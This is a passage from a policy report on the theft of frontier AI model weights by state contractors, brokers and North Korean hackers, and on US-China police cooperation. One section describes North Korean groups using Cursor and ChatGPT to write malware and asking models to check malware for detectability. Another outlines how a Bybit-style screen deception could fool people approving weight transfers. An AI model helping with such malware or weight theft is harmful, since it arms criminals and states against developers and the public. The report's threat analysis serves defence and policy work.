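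On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution; prosecutors had sought $35 million. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence that he knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to a foreign government, Zero Day reports.

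Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the US Treasury's statement in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Williams had seen signs of this when he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he went on to sell at least one more tool. The Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner and several associates, including Oleg Kucherov, an alleged member of Trickbot, a gang responsible for ransomware attacks on American hospitals. If he is a member, a supplier of American intelligence agencies was only one introduction away from a ransomware gang. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* explains that the State Department imposed its own sanctions under a 2023 law against the theft of trade secrets, which it used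 for the first time.

### How a government's tool reached criminals

Another set of hacking tools has passed from governments to criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. In February 2025, Google's researchers caught a customer of a commercial surveillance company using parts of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same tools against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the full kit on fake financial websites and were using it to steal cryptocurrency.

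Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, but their account doesn't prove that Williams sold it.

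The criminals added their own software for finding cryptocurrency wallets and left the expensive part, the exploits, unchanged. A gang could use stolen weights in the same way, by writing a small program around a model it could never have trained. But while the kit no longer works on iPhones with up-to-date software, an AI developer could not disable a stolen model with an update.

### When a private act counts as a state's

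International law has tests for deciding whether a state is responsible for a private person's actions. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in articles it adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts have relied on many of them as existing law.

A state is responsible for what its own officials do in their official role, even if they exceed their orders. This would cover most of the defendants in a case from 2021, in which the United States charged four hackers and alleged that three were officers of a provincial state security department, according to the Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. For everyone else, a state is responsible in any of these situations:

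- **Instruction.** The person carried out the act on the state's instructions. If the charges against Xu are true, his theft of the scientists' email meets this test.
- **Direction or control.** The state directed or controlled the operation in which the act took place. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this alone did not make it responsible for their abuses. It would have needed "effective control" of the operations concerned.
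- **Later adoption.** The state acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The court ruled in 1980 that this had turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

The control test is hard to meet. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control" of an organised armed group, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it to decide state responsibility. Under the court's stricter test, China would not be responsible for every i-Soon break-in merely because its ministries were the company's main customers.

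The United States does not always separate state hackers clearly from criminal ones. The State Department offered rewards for the i-Soon defendants under a programme for people who act "at the direction or under the control of a foreign government". On the same day, it offered rewards for Yin and Zhou under a programme against organised crime. Yet Zhou had sold data through i-Soon, and the US attorney in Washington said that both men had hacked for the Chinese government for years.

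These tests determine who is responsible for a theft, but not whether it was illegal. International law has no clear ban on peacetime espionage, so one government could be responsible for stealing weights without having broken any promise to the other.

### One theft, step by step

Suppose a bureau of the Ministry of State Security hires a private contractor to steal an American developer's unpublished weights. He delivers them but secretly keeps a copy and sells it to a broker, who resells it to a ransomware gang. Nobody has publicly documented such a case.

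| Step | State or non-state? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor copies the weights as ordered | state | he follows the bureau's instructions |
| He gives the bureau its copy | state | he is completing the job |
| He keeps another copy | probably non-state | nobody told him to, and the bureau does not control what he does with it |
| He sells it to a broker | non-state | he is acting for his own profit |
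| The gang attacks a hospital | non-state | no government has any part in the attack |
| The bureau learns of the sale and hires the gang to use the model for spying | state, for that spying | the gang now follows its instructions |

The contractor acts first as a state agent and then as a private criminal, possibly within the same hour. The third step is the least certain, because if the bureau closely supervised the whole operation, lawyers could argue that it also controlled how he stored the weights. If the bureau had told him to keep a backup, keeping it would be the state's act, but selling it would still be his own.

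The bureau would get the same weights with much less legal responsibility for how it got them if the hacker stole them on his own initiative and only then offered them for sale, as i-Soon often did with data. The theft would be a private act, because nobody had ordered or controlled it. The bureau would be responsible for buying stolen weights, but a secret purchase probably wouldn't count as adopting the theft, because adoption requires a state to acknowledge the act as its own.

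An officer could also keep a copy. If he did so as part of his job, the state would be responsible even if he broke its rules. If he sold the copy purely for his own benefit, the sale would generally count as private conduct.

Keeping a copy costs the contractor almost nothing, so he gains by selling it if

R > q × D

where R is the price, q is the chance that the ministry catches him and D is what he would lose if it did. Williams's contracts promised about $4 million for eight tools, or $500,000 each. At that price and with a 5% chance of being caught, the contractor would need to stand to lose more than $10 million before the sale stopped being worthwhile. The threat of a long prison sentence might be enough. But Williams risked prison too, and he made his last sale after he knew that the FBI was investigating.

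### What a promise about non-state actors would miss

If both governments promised only to stop "non-state actors" from getting frontier weights, either could evade the promise by describing its contractors in whichever way was convenient. If a Chinese contractor stole American weights and Washington accused Beijing of ordering the theft, Beijing could say that he was a criminal it did not control. If Washington instead asked Beijing to stop him under the agreement, Chinese officials could quietly treat his work as state business that the promise did not cover. An American agency that used contractors to steal Chinese weights could do the same.

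The ministry could also stop giving orders and instead buy whatever freelancers brought it. It would then be paying non-state actors to do what it had promised to prevent, but the other government would struggle to prove it. Prosecutors say hiding the government's role is already one purpose of China's contractor system.

The control test can make side sales more likely. To stop them, a ministry would have to watch its contractors closely, for example by making them work on government computers and searching them when they leave. If the theft later came to light, these measures would be evidence that the ministry had controlled it. A ministry that cares most about deniability therefore has a reason to supervise its contractors loosely.

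International rules partly offset that incentive. In 2015 a UN group that included American and Chinese experts agreed that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts online, and should seek to stop non-state actors from using their territory for such acts. Under that standard, a ministry that knew of the spare copy could not excuse itself by showing it hadn't ordered the sale. But the standard isn't binding, and it doesn't settle whether stealing weights is an internationally wrongful act.

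Each government could promise to stop anyone outside its own agencies from keeping, selling or passing on weights copied without the developer's permission, no matter who ordered the copying. This would be harder to evade than a promise that depended on who the thief was. It would cover both contractors who keep a spare copy and brokers, without requiring either government to admit to a theft. It would not stop state spying, but a ministry that used contractors would have to take every copy from them or do the work itself.

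Even a promise limited to non-state actors would give a government some reason to discipline its contractors. When a contractor sells stolen weights, the ministry already loses exclusive control of them, and the buyer may attack China. Jiang's rule against hacking inside China would bind a contractor who wanted protection, but not a foreign gang that bought weights from his broker. The promise would also make such sales a diplomatic problem and give leaders in Beijing grounds to impose rules on local bureaus. They would need those grounds because i-Soon alone dealt with at least 43 bureaus, and the central government may not know everything each one buys.

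Each government would find it hard to see whether the other was punishing its contractors. The United States could put Williams on trial because he had stolen from an American company. If he had copied a Chinese model for an American agency and then sold it, a public trial would have exposed the agency's own theft. Beijing would have the same problem with a contractor who stole an American model for the state and then sold it, and might punish him in secret or charge him with an unrelated crime. That could deter other contractors who heard about it, but it would give Washington no evidence that China had kept its promise.

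## North Korea's hackers as a test of common ground

North Korea's intelligence service robs cryptocurrency exchanges much as a criminal gang would, and the money helps pay for nuclear weapons. Many of its hackers work from China or launder the stolen money there. The United States and China would both have reason to worry if North Korea obtained frontier weights, so China's treatment of these hackers is some of the best evidence of how it would treat people who steal model weights. But a promise about non-state actors, read literally, would not cover these hackers, because they work for a state.

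### The thefts

On 29 October 2026 about $6.3 billion left the wallets of Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI named a group it calls TraderTraitor, which it had also blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

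Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "a trite provocation", and President Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Boston 25 News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack*. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI has not publicly named any individuals or established how the thieves got in. But two companies that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, blamed the same group within a day of the theft.

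Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in 2025 and at least $6.75 billion in all the years up to then, according to CoinGeek's *North Korea arrests state-trained hackers over bank attacks* (2026). If the FBI is right, the Binance theft nearly equalled that total in one day.

The Bybit theft matters to AI developers mainly because the same method could work against them. Bybit required several people to approve each large transfer. The thieves took over the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the approval software, and altered the web page that the approvers saw. The approvers signed a transfer to the thieves because it looked routine. If an AI developer requires several people to approve any transfer of weights, an intruder who controls what appears on their screens could deceive them in the same way.

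Weights would be harder to steal than cryptocurrency in one respect, because a terabyte of weights has to leave through a connection that the developer may limit or monitor, whereas a cryptocurrency transfer is a short message. But the victim would be worse off after a theft of weights, because a copied model has no address that others can block. Tether, Circle and other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion of Binance's money within a day, and the FBI published 628 addresses for exchanges to block.

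The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries that includes the United States but not China, judges that North Korea's hackers are approaching the sophistication of China's and Russia's. Its members are all critics of North Korea, but the thefts make the judgement believable. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) places TraderTraitor in the 110 Research Institute, part of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a military intelligence agency. Such a unit probably belongs in OC4 on RAND's scale. The leading American laboratories are at about SL3 and have not built their defences to stop a unit of that level.

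### Workers under false names

North Korea also gets its people hired by foreign companies. Anton Koh, a software developer who later defected, worked from a state-run dormitory in China where about ten men shared two bedrooms. He messaged dozens of Americans a day, looking for any who would lend him their identities, according to Hindustan Times' *A Defector Explains the Remote-Work Scam Helping North Korea Pay for Nukes*. Usually, the employer posts a laptop to an accomplice's home in the United States, and the North Korean controls it from abroad so that he appears to be working there. A house with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

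These workers earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, according to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*. Some also copy confidential data, leave hidden ways back into the network, or, after being dismissed, threaten to publish what they took. In October 2026, American authorities announced that they had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026) reports that the scheme involved more than 70 American companies.

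In one known case, American prosecutors said in June 2025 that a member of such a scheme had accessed files, including export-controlled data, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The contractor does not make frontier models, so the case shows only that the method works against companies with military secrets.

A new remote employee at a frontier developer would be unlikely to join the few dozen people who can reach the weights, but he could still help hackers from inside the network. He also might not need the weights if he could use a model without its filters. A North Korean with a borrowed identity might have got past the weak vetting of the contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological filters, though no such case has been reported.

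### What North Korea does with AI

North Korean hackers already use American AI products. The security company Expel found that a group it calls HexagonalRodent sends software developers fake job offers and then coding tests containing malware. The group used the AI programming tool Cursor to write malware and ChatGPT for technical help, according to Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026). Some members asked American models to inspect the tests for malware, probably to learn how to hide it better. Cursor blocked the accounts. OpenAI described the use of ChatGPT as limited and said its safety systems had redirected openly malicious requests.

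A second group has been preparing to work without such companies. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians said that Kimsuky, which specialises in espionage, had built its own language-model tools, according to KSL's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*. Kimsuky had set up programs such as Ollama and GPT4All, which run open-weight models on the user's own machine, so that it could process sensitive documents without sending them to an outside service. Rzeczpospolita's *Pjongjang inwestuje w AI dla hakerów* cautions that nobody had independently verified the findings. This setup suggests why Kimsuky would want a stolen frontier model, but it is not evidence that the group could run one, because people mostly use these programs to run small models.

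North Korea could easily pay for the servers needed to run a stolen model, and its workers have practice at renting things under other people's names. It could also sell copies to any gang that can afford one. MSMT describes North Korean hackers selling exploits and stolen data, and working with Russian-speaking criminals.

Pyongyang might even lose control of its own copy of the weights. CoinGeek relays a report by the South Korean outlet Daily NK that former state hackers broke into North Korea's central bank and its Foreign Trade Bank, converted the stolen money into cryptocurrency and laundered it through brokers in China. The report rests on one anonymous source. If true, North Korea has the same trouble with its hackers that China has with contractors who sell on the side.

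### Chinese territory, networks and brokers

North Korea has few internet connections, and traffic from them attracts attention, so many of its cyber workers live abroad. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) found that 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers were in China between January 2024 and September 2025, the overwhelming majority of those it identified overseas. One state company, Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology, sent teams to Shenyang and Dandong in China and used Chinese citizens' bank accounts to hide the source of its income. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in November 2025, along with several North Korean bankers.

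Stolen cryptocurrency usually reaches China late in the laundering process. The thieves first swap it for a widely used cryptocurrency such as ether. They then move it through exchange services that make few checks on their customers, which makes it harder to trace. Finally, private "over-the-counter" traders, many of them in China, buy it for ordinary money. MSMT found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder the proceeds of thefts or IT work.

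China has banned cryptocurrency trading since 2021, so its police could pursue these traders without first deciding whether to enforce sanctions. Beijing would also find it hard to claim ignorance, because in 2024 some MSMT members gave it most of the information about China that later appeared in the 2025 report, including the names of North Korean and Chinese suspects.

China can host hackers without directing them, and outsiders sometimes cannot tell whom a hacker there serves. After researchers broke into the computer of one who had attacked South Korea's government, experts disagreed about whether he worked for Beijing, Pyongyang or both, according to The Diplomat's *China hacked South Korea's government but was it really North Korea* (2025). If such a hacker stole AI weights, Washington might accuse the wrong government.

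### Monitoring without China

China voted for the UN resolutions that these arrangements violate. Resolution 2270 of 2016 requires states to expel anyone who works for the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Resolution 2397 of 2017 required them to send home, by December 2019, nearly all North Koreans earning money on their territory.

Until 2024 a UN panel of experts, which included a Chinese and a Russian member, investigated sanctions violations. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024 while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. The 11 countries set up the MSMT that October. They still want the Security Council to restore the panel, according to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by the British foreign ministry.

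The MSMT can publish intelligence that a panel with Russian and Chinese members might have blocked or weakened. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) credits it with giving a more concrete picture of the IT operation's size and its place in the North Korean state. But Beijing has no part in the findings and can dismiss them as the work of America's allies. A joint body on AI theft would also have to choose between publishing specific evidence and getting China's approval for what it publishes.

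The new body's publications have led to more sanctions, but not to a visible change in Beijing. In late October 2026, its members and the European Union issued a statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers. Pyongyang called the statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

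### What Beijing has done

China has sent some North Korean workers home. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) counts 10,000 to 20,000 who left between 2023 and 2025, out of a workforce it now puts at 20,000 to 70,000. This was probably not a crackdown, since many workers were overdue to return after North Korea kept its border shut during the pandemic, and about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026.

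The clearest reported action against a North Korean IT specialist followed a theft from China itself. In April 2025, according to Asia Times, police in Shenyang arrested a man with apparent links to North Korea's main missile development agency and accused him of stealing drone secrets. Pyongyang reportedly responded by recalling IT staff from China. The story came from the South Korean agency Yonhap, but censors let several Chinese websites repeat it, which suggests that Beijing did not mind the warning reaching Pyongyang.

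In a second case, by contrast, the hacker Pae Yong-ju had allegedly taken information from Chinese military institutions as well as South Korean ones. Chinese authorities arrested him when he tried to defect to the South, and he ended up in North Korean custody. North Korea interrogated him in its Beijing embassy for about a year and flew him home in August 2023, disguised as a patient in plaster casts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea runs secret Beijing site to interrogate defectors*. The account comes from a human rights group that interviewed more than ten current and former North Korean officials. It does not establish whether the Chinese police knew of the alleged theft from Chinese institutions. If they did, China put its arrangement with North Korea ahead of punishing him.

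Chinese police can pursue hackers vigorously when the victims are Chinese. In June 2026 they brought back from Vietnam the alleged leader of a group that used the "Silver Fox" malware, and officers in several regions arrested 11 other suspects, according to Global Times' *China repatriates suspect in computer system sabotage case from Vietnam* (2026). Police valued one such group's takings at just over 3 million yuan (about $443,000), less than 0.01% of what Binance lost.

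### Why China might act, and why it might not

Beijing props up North Korea because a collapse could send refugees across the border and remove the buffer between China and American troops in South Korea, as OODAloop's *China's arrest of North Korea spy reveals cracks in Xi Kim alliance* explains. Stolen money also helps prevent a collapse, without China having to pay. MSMT estimates that North Korea earned $450 million to $800 million from all its overseas labourers in 2025. Even if partners keep half of the Binance money frozen, the other half would exceed three years of those earnings at $800 million a year.

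Pressure could also push Kim Jong Un closer to Moscow. Russia already hosts 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean labourers and pays some of them up to five times what they would earn in China. When American enforcement tightened in 2024, some IT workers turned to European employers, according to CSIS. If China expelled the IT workers it hosts, many could probably keep working from Russia, and Beijing would lose influence in exchange for a modest gain in security.

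North Korea's hacking also works against China's interests. The thefts fund missiles and warheads that give the United States a reason to keep more forces near China, and the laundering helps Chinese brokers hide money transfers from the authorities. The hackers have also damaged China directly. The WannaCry worm, which used a stolen American tool, spread to China in 2017. According to MSMT, it came from a unit of North Korea's 110 Research Institute.

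American policy adds to the uncertainty. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, wants sanctions on more of North Korea's helpers in China and diplomatic pressure on host countries to expel its hackers. But Trump wants to revive talks with Kim, and he has cast doubt on his own FBI's finding about Binance. Chinese officials have little reason to strain relations with Pyongyang over an accusation the American president does not endorse.

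### Whether weights would be different

Stolen weights might alarm Beijing far more than stolen cryptocurrency. The victims of the big thefts are mostly exchanges outside China and their customers, whereas North Korea could use a model against Chinese banks or ministries. A model might also speed up North Korea's weapons research and make the country less dependent on China. Beijing has acted before when North Korean behaviour frightened it enough. After the nuclear and long-range missile tests of 2017, China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in a year, although sanctions enforcement later weakened. Fear of an American attack on North Korea may have moved Beijing as much as the tests did.

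The other reading is that China would also tolerate North Korea's theft of model weights. China already tolerates a nuclear-armed North Korea, which is a greater danger than most stolen models would be. It did not send North Korea's hackers home after WannaCry. The theft of an American model would embarrass Washington, and Chinese agencies might be able to get a copy. North Korea can also download strong Chinese models for free, so Chinese officials might think a stolen American one would add little.

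Beijing appears to act when China is the victim and seldom otherwise, a narrower rule that fits the evidence better than either reading does. Under this rule, Beijing would respond firmly if North Korea stole unpublished weights from a Chinese developer, but weakly if it stole them from an American developer, at least until someone used the model against China. The rule rests on a few cases, some of which come from unnamed sources or advocacy groups. No public case has tested how Beijing would respond to a stolen frontier model, which is more dangerous than cryptocurrency and less obviously a weapon than a missile.

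### Acts that would tell the readings apart

An act is informative if one reading makes it much likelier than the other does. In the language of probability,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the act if weights alarm Beijing ÷ chance of the act if its tolerance extends to them)

The percentages below are invented to illustrate this. Each row starts from even odds and concerns North Korean thieves.

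| What observers see | Chance if weights alarm Beijing | Chance if tolerance extends | Probability of alarm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China arrests someone for stealing a *Chinese* model | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| After an American warning, China shuts down servers running a stolen *American* model | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| China expels IT workers who apply to foreign AI developers, but leaves the others | 30% | 5% | 86% |
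| China receives precise details of a stolen American model on its territory and does nothing for months | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| China does not publicly blame North Korea for a theft of weights | 90% | 98% | 48% |

Washington would learn little from a Chinese arrest over a Chinese model, even if it made headlines, because China has reason to protect its own models whether or not it wants to help protect American ones. Washington would learn even less from public silence, since Beijing prefers to handle Pyongyang in private. Useful evidence would come from Chinese actions that protect an American developer even though they strain China's relations with North Korea.

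Washington could look for the expulsions before any weights are stolen. It could give Beijing the names and addresses of workers in China who are applying to AI developers in both countries, and watch whether the applications stop. The test is imperfect because the workers might change names, or Pyongyang might recall them without any Chinese pressure. Washington could also watch whether China arrests the brokers who handled the Binance money, either on its own initiative or after a formal request for legal assistance. If Beijing acted against the workers seeking jobs at AI companies but not the brokers, that would be the best evidence that it treats weights differently.

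## Police and court cooperation against criminal model theft

If the United States formally asked China for help against the brokers who handled the Binance money, it would do so under an agreement the two countries signed in June 2000. The same agreement would apply if a gang stole an AI model's weights in one country and kept them on a server in the other. The two governments have since added other channels, but the ones for dealing with hacking are now mostly inactive.

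### The channels and their condition in 2026

Mutual legal assistance means that one country's authorities gather evidence for another country's criminal case. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2000) allows the US and China to ask each other to question witnesses, produce records, find people, search premises and seize evidence. Requests pass between the US Attorney General and China's Ministry of Justice. Either country can refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own laws, if the case is political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests". It must consult the other side before refusing and must give reasons.

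The *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018), as published by China Daily, forbids anyone in China to give a foreign state evidence for a criminal case except as the law provides. A Chinese hosting company therefore can't simply tell an American investigator who rented a server.

Official requests have produced little for the Americans. The Washington Times (2020), citing court filings, reported that the Justice Department had made 50 requests for bank records in a decade and received no relevant records in 35 cases. The ten most recent requests had brought at most one response.

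The department was trying to bypass the agreement at the time. In December 2017 it had subpoenaed three Chinese banks about a Hong Kong company it suspected of being a North Korean front, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. China's Justice Ministry promised to help if the request came through the agreement. American judges enforced the subpoenas anyway, accepting that a request under the agreement would "likely prove ineffective", according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *DC Circuit Court requires subpoenaed Chinese banks to produce documents*. The department had an incentive to portray the route as useless, and requests for other kinds of evidence may have fared better. This is hard to know because few cases are public, as Scolaro (2019) points out in *The Past, Present, and Future of United States-China Mutual Legal Assistance*.

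The two countries have no extradition treaty, but they sometimes hand over fugitives. In July 2026 China gave the United States a man wanted for serious violent crimes, including the suspected murder of his spouse. Days earlier the United States had sent back a fugitive accused of kidnapping and killing Chinese citizens abroad, according to Reuters' *China's top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation*. Without a treaty, the host country usually deports the fugitive. This works for a foreigner the host country wants to remove, but Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens.

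US and Chinese officials have handled fugitives and other shared cases through a Joint Liaison Group since 1998. Obama and Xi added a channel for computer crime in September 2015 and made two promises. The first was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. Only the second, on police work, would apply to a gang working for itself. Under it, each government would answer the other's requests promptly, collect electronic evidence and act against malicious activity from its own territory. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) also announced a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue on cybercrime.

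The ministers first met that December. They agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, and they named trade secret theft among the crimes to investigate together, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). The hotline took more than 14 months to launch. It was in place by their third meeting, in December 2016, and by then they were also keeping a status report on individual cases, according to the department's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

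The Trump administration replaced this dialogue in October 2017 with one that also covered drugs, deportations and fugitives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) says the two sides reaffirmed the 2015 promises, kept the hotline and hoped to meet again in 2018. The second meeting apparently never took place.

| Channel | Since | Condition in 2026 |
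|---|---|---|
| Joint Liaison Group | 1998 | unclear; Chinese summaries of this year's police talks don't mention it |
| Mutual legal assistance agreement | 2000 | still the legal route for evidence |
| Anti-drug intelligence exchange | 2002 | active; met in February |
| Cybercrime hotline | 2016 | no public sign of use |
| Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue | 2017 | apparently dormant after one meeting |
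| Talks between the FBI director and China's police minister | November 2025 (current round) | active; met in July |

Neither of the active channels is known to deal with hacking. Global Times' *China, US discuss deeper cooperation on drugs, fraud and fugitives* reports that FBI Director Kash Patel and China's police minister, Wang Xiaohong, discussed drugs, online fraud, child pornography, money laundering and fugitives when they met in Beijing on 24 July. Two weeks later, China's foreign ministry said it was ready for more cooperation "in the spirit of equality, respect and mutual benefit", according to Xinhua's *China open to enhancing dialogue with U.S. law enforcement authorities* (2026). Such cooperation could include theft of weights, but the statement does not commit Beijing to anything.

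### Whether the 2015 agreement worked

The best-known evidence concerns the first promise, on commercial spying. The security company FireEye reviewed 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 break-ins between February 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them on American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that more than 70 break-ins were under way in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. These monthly figures apparently count a break-in in every month it lasted, since 262 break-ins over 40 months average fewer than seven a month. The fall may therefore reflect shorter break-ins as well as fewer new ones.

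Security executives and government advisers told Reuters in June 2016 that China seemed to be keeping its word (Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)). But the decline in hacking had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributes it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for themselves, and security companies' publicity about Chinese hacking units. American pressure was also a factor. Washington charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

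The hackers may also have become harder to catch. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, suggest that Beijing was already moving this work from easily detected army units to more skilled operators at the Ministry of State Security. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so its figures can't show whether break-ins became rarer or better hidden. One expert also told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was small. The timing does show that the agreement cannot have caused most of the decline, though the threat of sanctions that led to the agreement may have prolonged the decline.

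By 2018, security companies were reporting new Chinese attacks on American firms. That November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. According to Segal, an Australian think tank had already found that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to three countries. But CNAS (2018) found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the agreement's terms. These judgements differ partly because whether a theft breaks the promise depends on its motive. A hacker who steals navigation software may be helping the army or a manufacturer, and the victim usually can't tell which. Joyce had access to secret intelligence, which gives his view more weight, but he also worked for an administration that was fighting a trade war with China.

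Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of Chinese hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, or it may have decided it had little to gain from keeping its promise once Washington imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese companies. To support the second explanation, they note that Chinese hacking increased in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, as it fell in the United States. If that explanation is right, an agreement on model theft would also be at risk whenever relations worsened.

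There is much less evidence about the second promise, on police work, and what there is looks bad. American prosecutors charged three men linked to Boyusec, a Chinese company that claimed to sell security services, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble, and with taking trade secrets from one victim between December 2015 and March 2016, just after the agreement. The Justice Department asked China for help at the October 2017 dialogue. "We received no meaningful response," a spokesperson told CyberScoop (*DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*). The department announced the charges that November, although the men were unlikely to face an American court (Associated Press' *Prosecutors say Chinese cyber firm was front for hackers* (2017)).

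An arrest can also leave doubt about who committed the crime. American officials had blamed the Chinese state for the theft of some 22 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management. In late 2015 American newspapers reported that China had arrested hackers over the theft, and Chinese state media called it an ordinary crime. Outsiders could not tell whether the people arrested were the thieves or scapegoats.

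### Drugs, scams and laundered money

Police cooperation has worked best where China had victims of its own or received something in return. On drugs, China has usually received something. Xi promised in December 2018 to control all fentanyl-type drugs as a single class, at the dinner where he and Trump agreed to a tariff truce. China did so the next May. That November, a court in the northern city of Xingtai convicted nine people of smuggling fentanyl to the United States, in a case that began with an American tip.

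In August 2022 Beijing suspended cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, criminal legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants because US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. This was its one formal suspension of such cooperation in recent years. Drug cooperation resumed 15 months later, when Washington lifted export restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory. In October 2025 Trump halved a 20% tariff in return for Chinese action on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Washington has made concessions in return for cooperation at least three times, including these two.

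The anti-drug intelligence exchange has been more modest and has lasted longer. Officials held its eleventh meeting in February 2026 and discussed joint cases, control of chemicals, illegal online content and money laundering, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. continue anti-drug intelligence exchange* (2026). They have met about once every two years since 2002, a schedule that suits work against year-round drug smuggling but would help little with a single urgent model theft.

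Online fraud needs less bargaining because the gangs rob people in both countries. This year Chinese, American and Emirati police jointly caught 276 suspects in Dubai, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026). But the two governments still compete when a case involves something valuable. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, a Chinese-born tycoon in Cambodia, with running scam compounds, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. A Chinese government agency then suggested that American state hackers had stolen the bitcoin earlier. In January 2026 Cambodia sent Chen to China, while the United States still holds the bitcoin. A stolen frontier model could lead to the same contest, except that both governments could end up with a copy.

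Cooperation against money laundering grew mostly out of the drug talks, and the 2022 suspension affected it too. Beijing benefits from this cooperation because the underground bankers who launder money for drug cartels also help wealthy Chinese move savings abroad illegally. In June 2024 Chinese police, acting on a US tip, announced the arrest of a man suspected of laundering drug money. Theft of an American model would harm China less directly, and Beijing might want something in return for its help. The obvious request would be looser limits on chips, a much larger concession for Washington than access to a police laboratory was.

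### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually fill some of the gaps in the 2000 agreement. Russia proposed the new treaty in 2017, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. It sets standards for collecting and sharing electronic evidence and creates a 24-hour network of contacts, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. Hacking into a computer to copy weights would fall under its ban on illegal access.

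China signed the UN cybercrime treaty in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not (The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries in signing UN cybercrime*). Human rights groups fear that governments would use its evidence-sharing rules to target dissidents and journalists. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention, an older European treaty with similar rules on evidence, but China has never joined it. No treaty therefore requires either country to freeze computer data quickly for the other.

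The UN convention won't help soon, because it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it, and Vietnam was only the third, in April 2026 (Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*). Countries can sign it until the end of 2026 and can still join after that.

### An American model on a Chinese server

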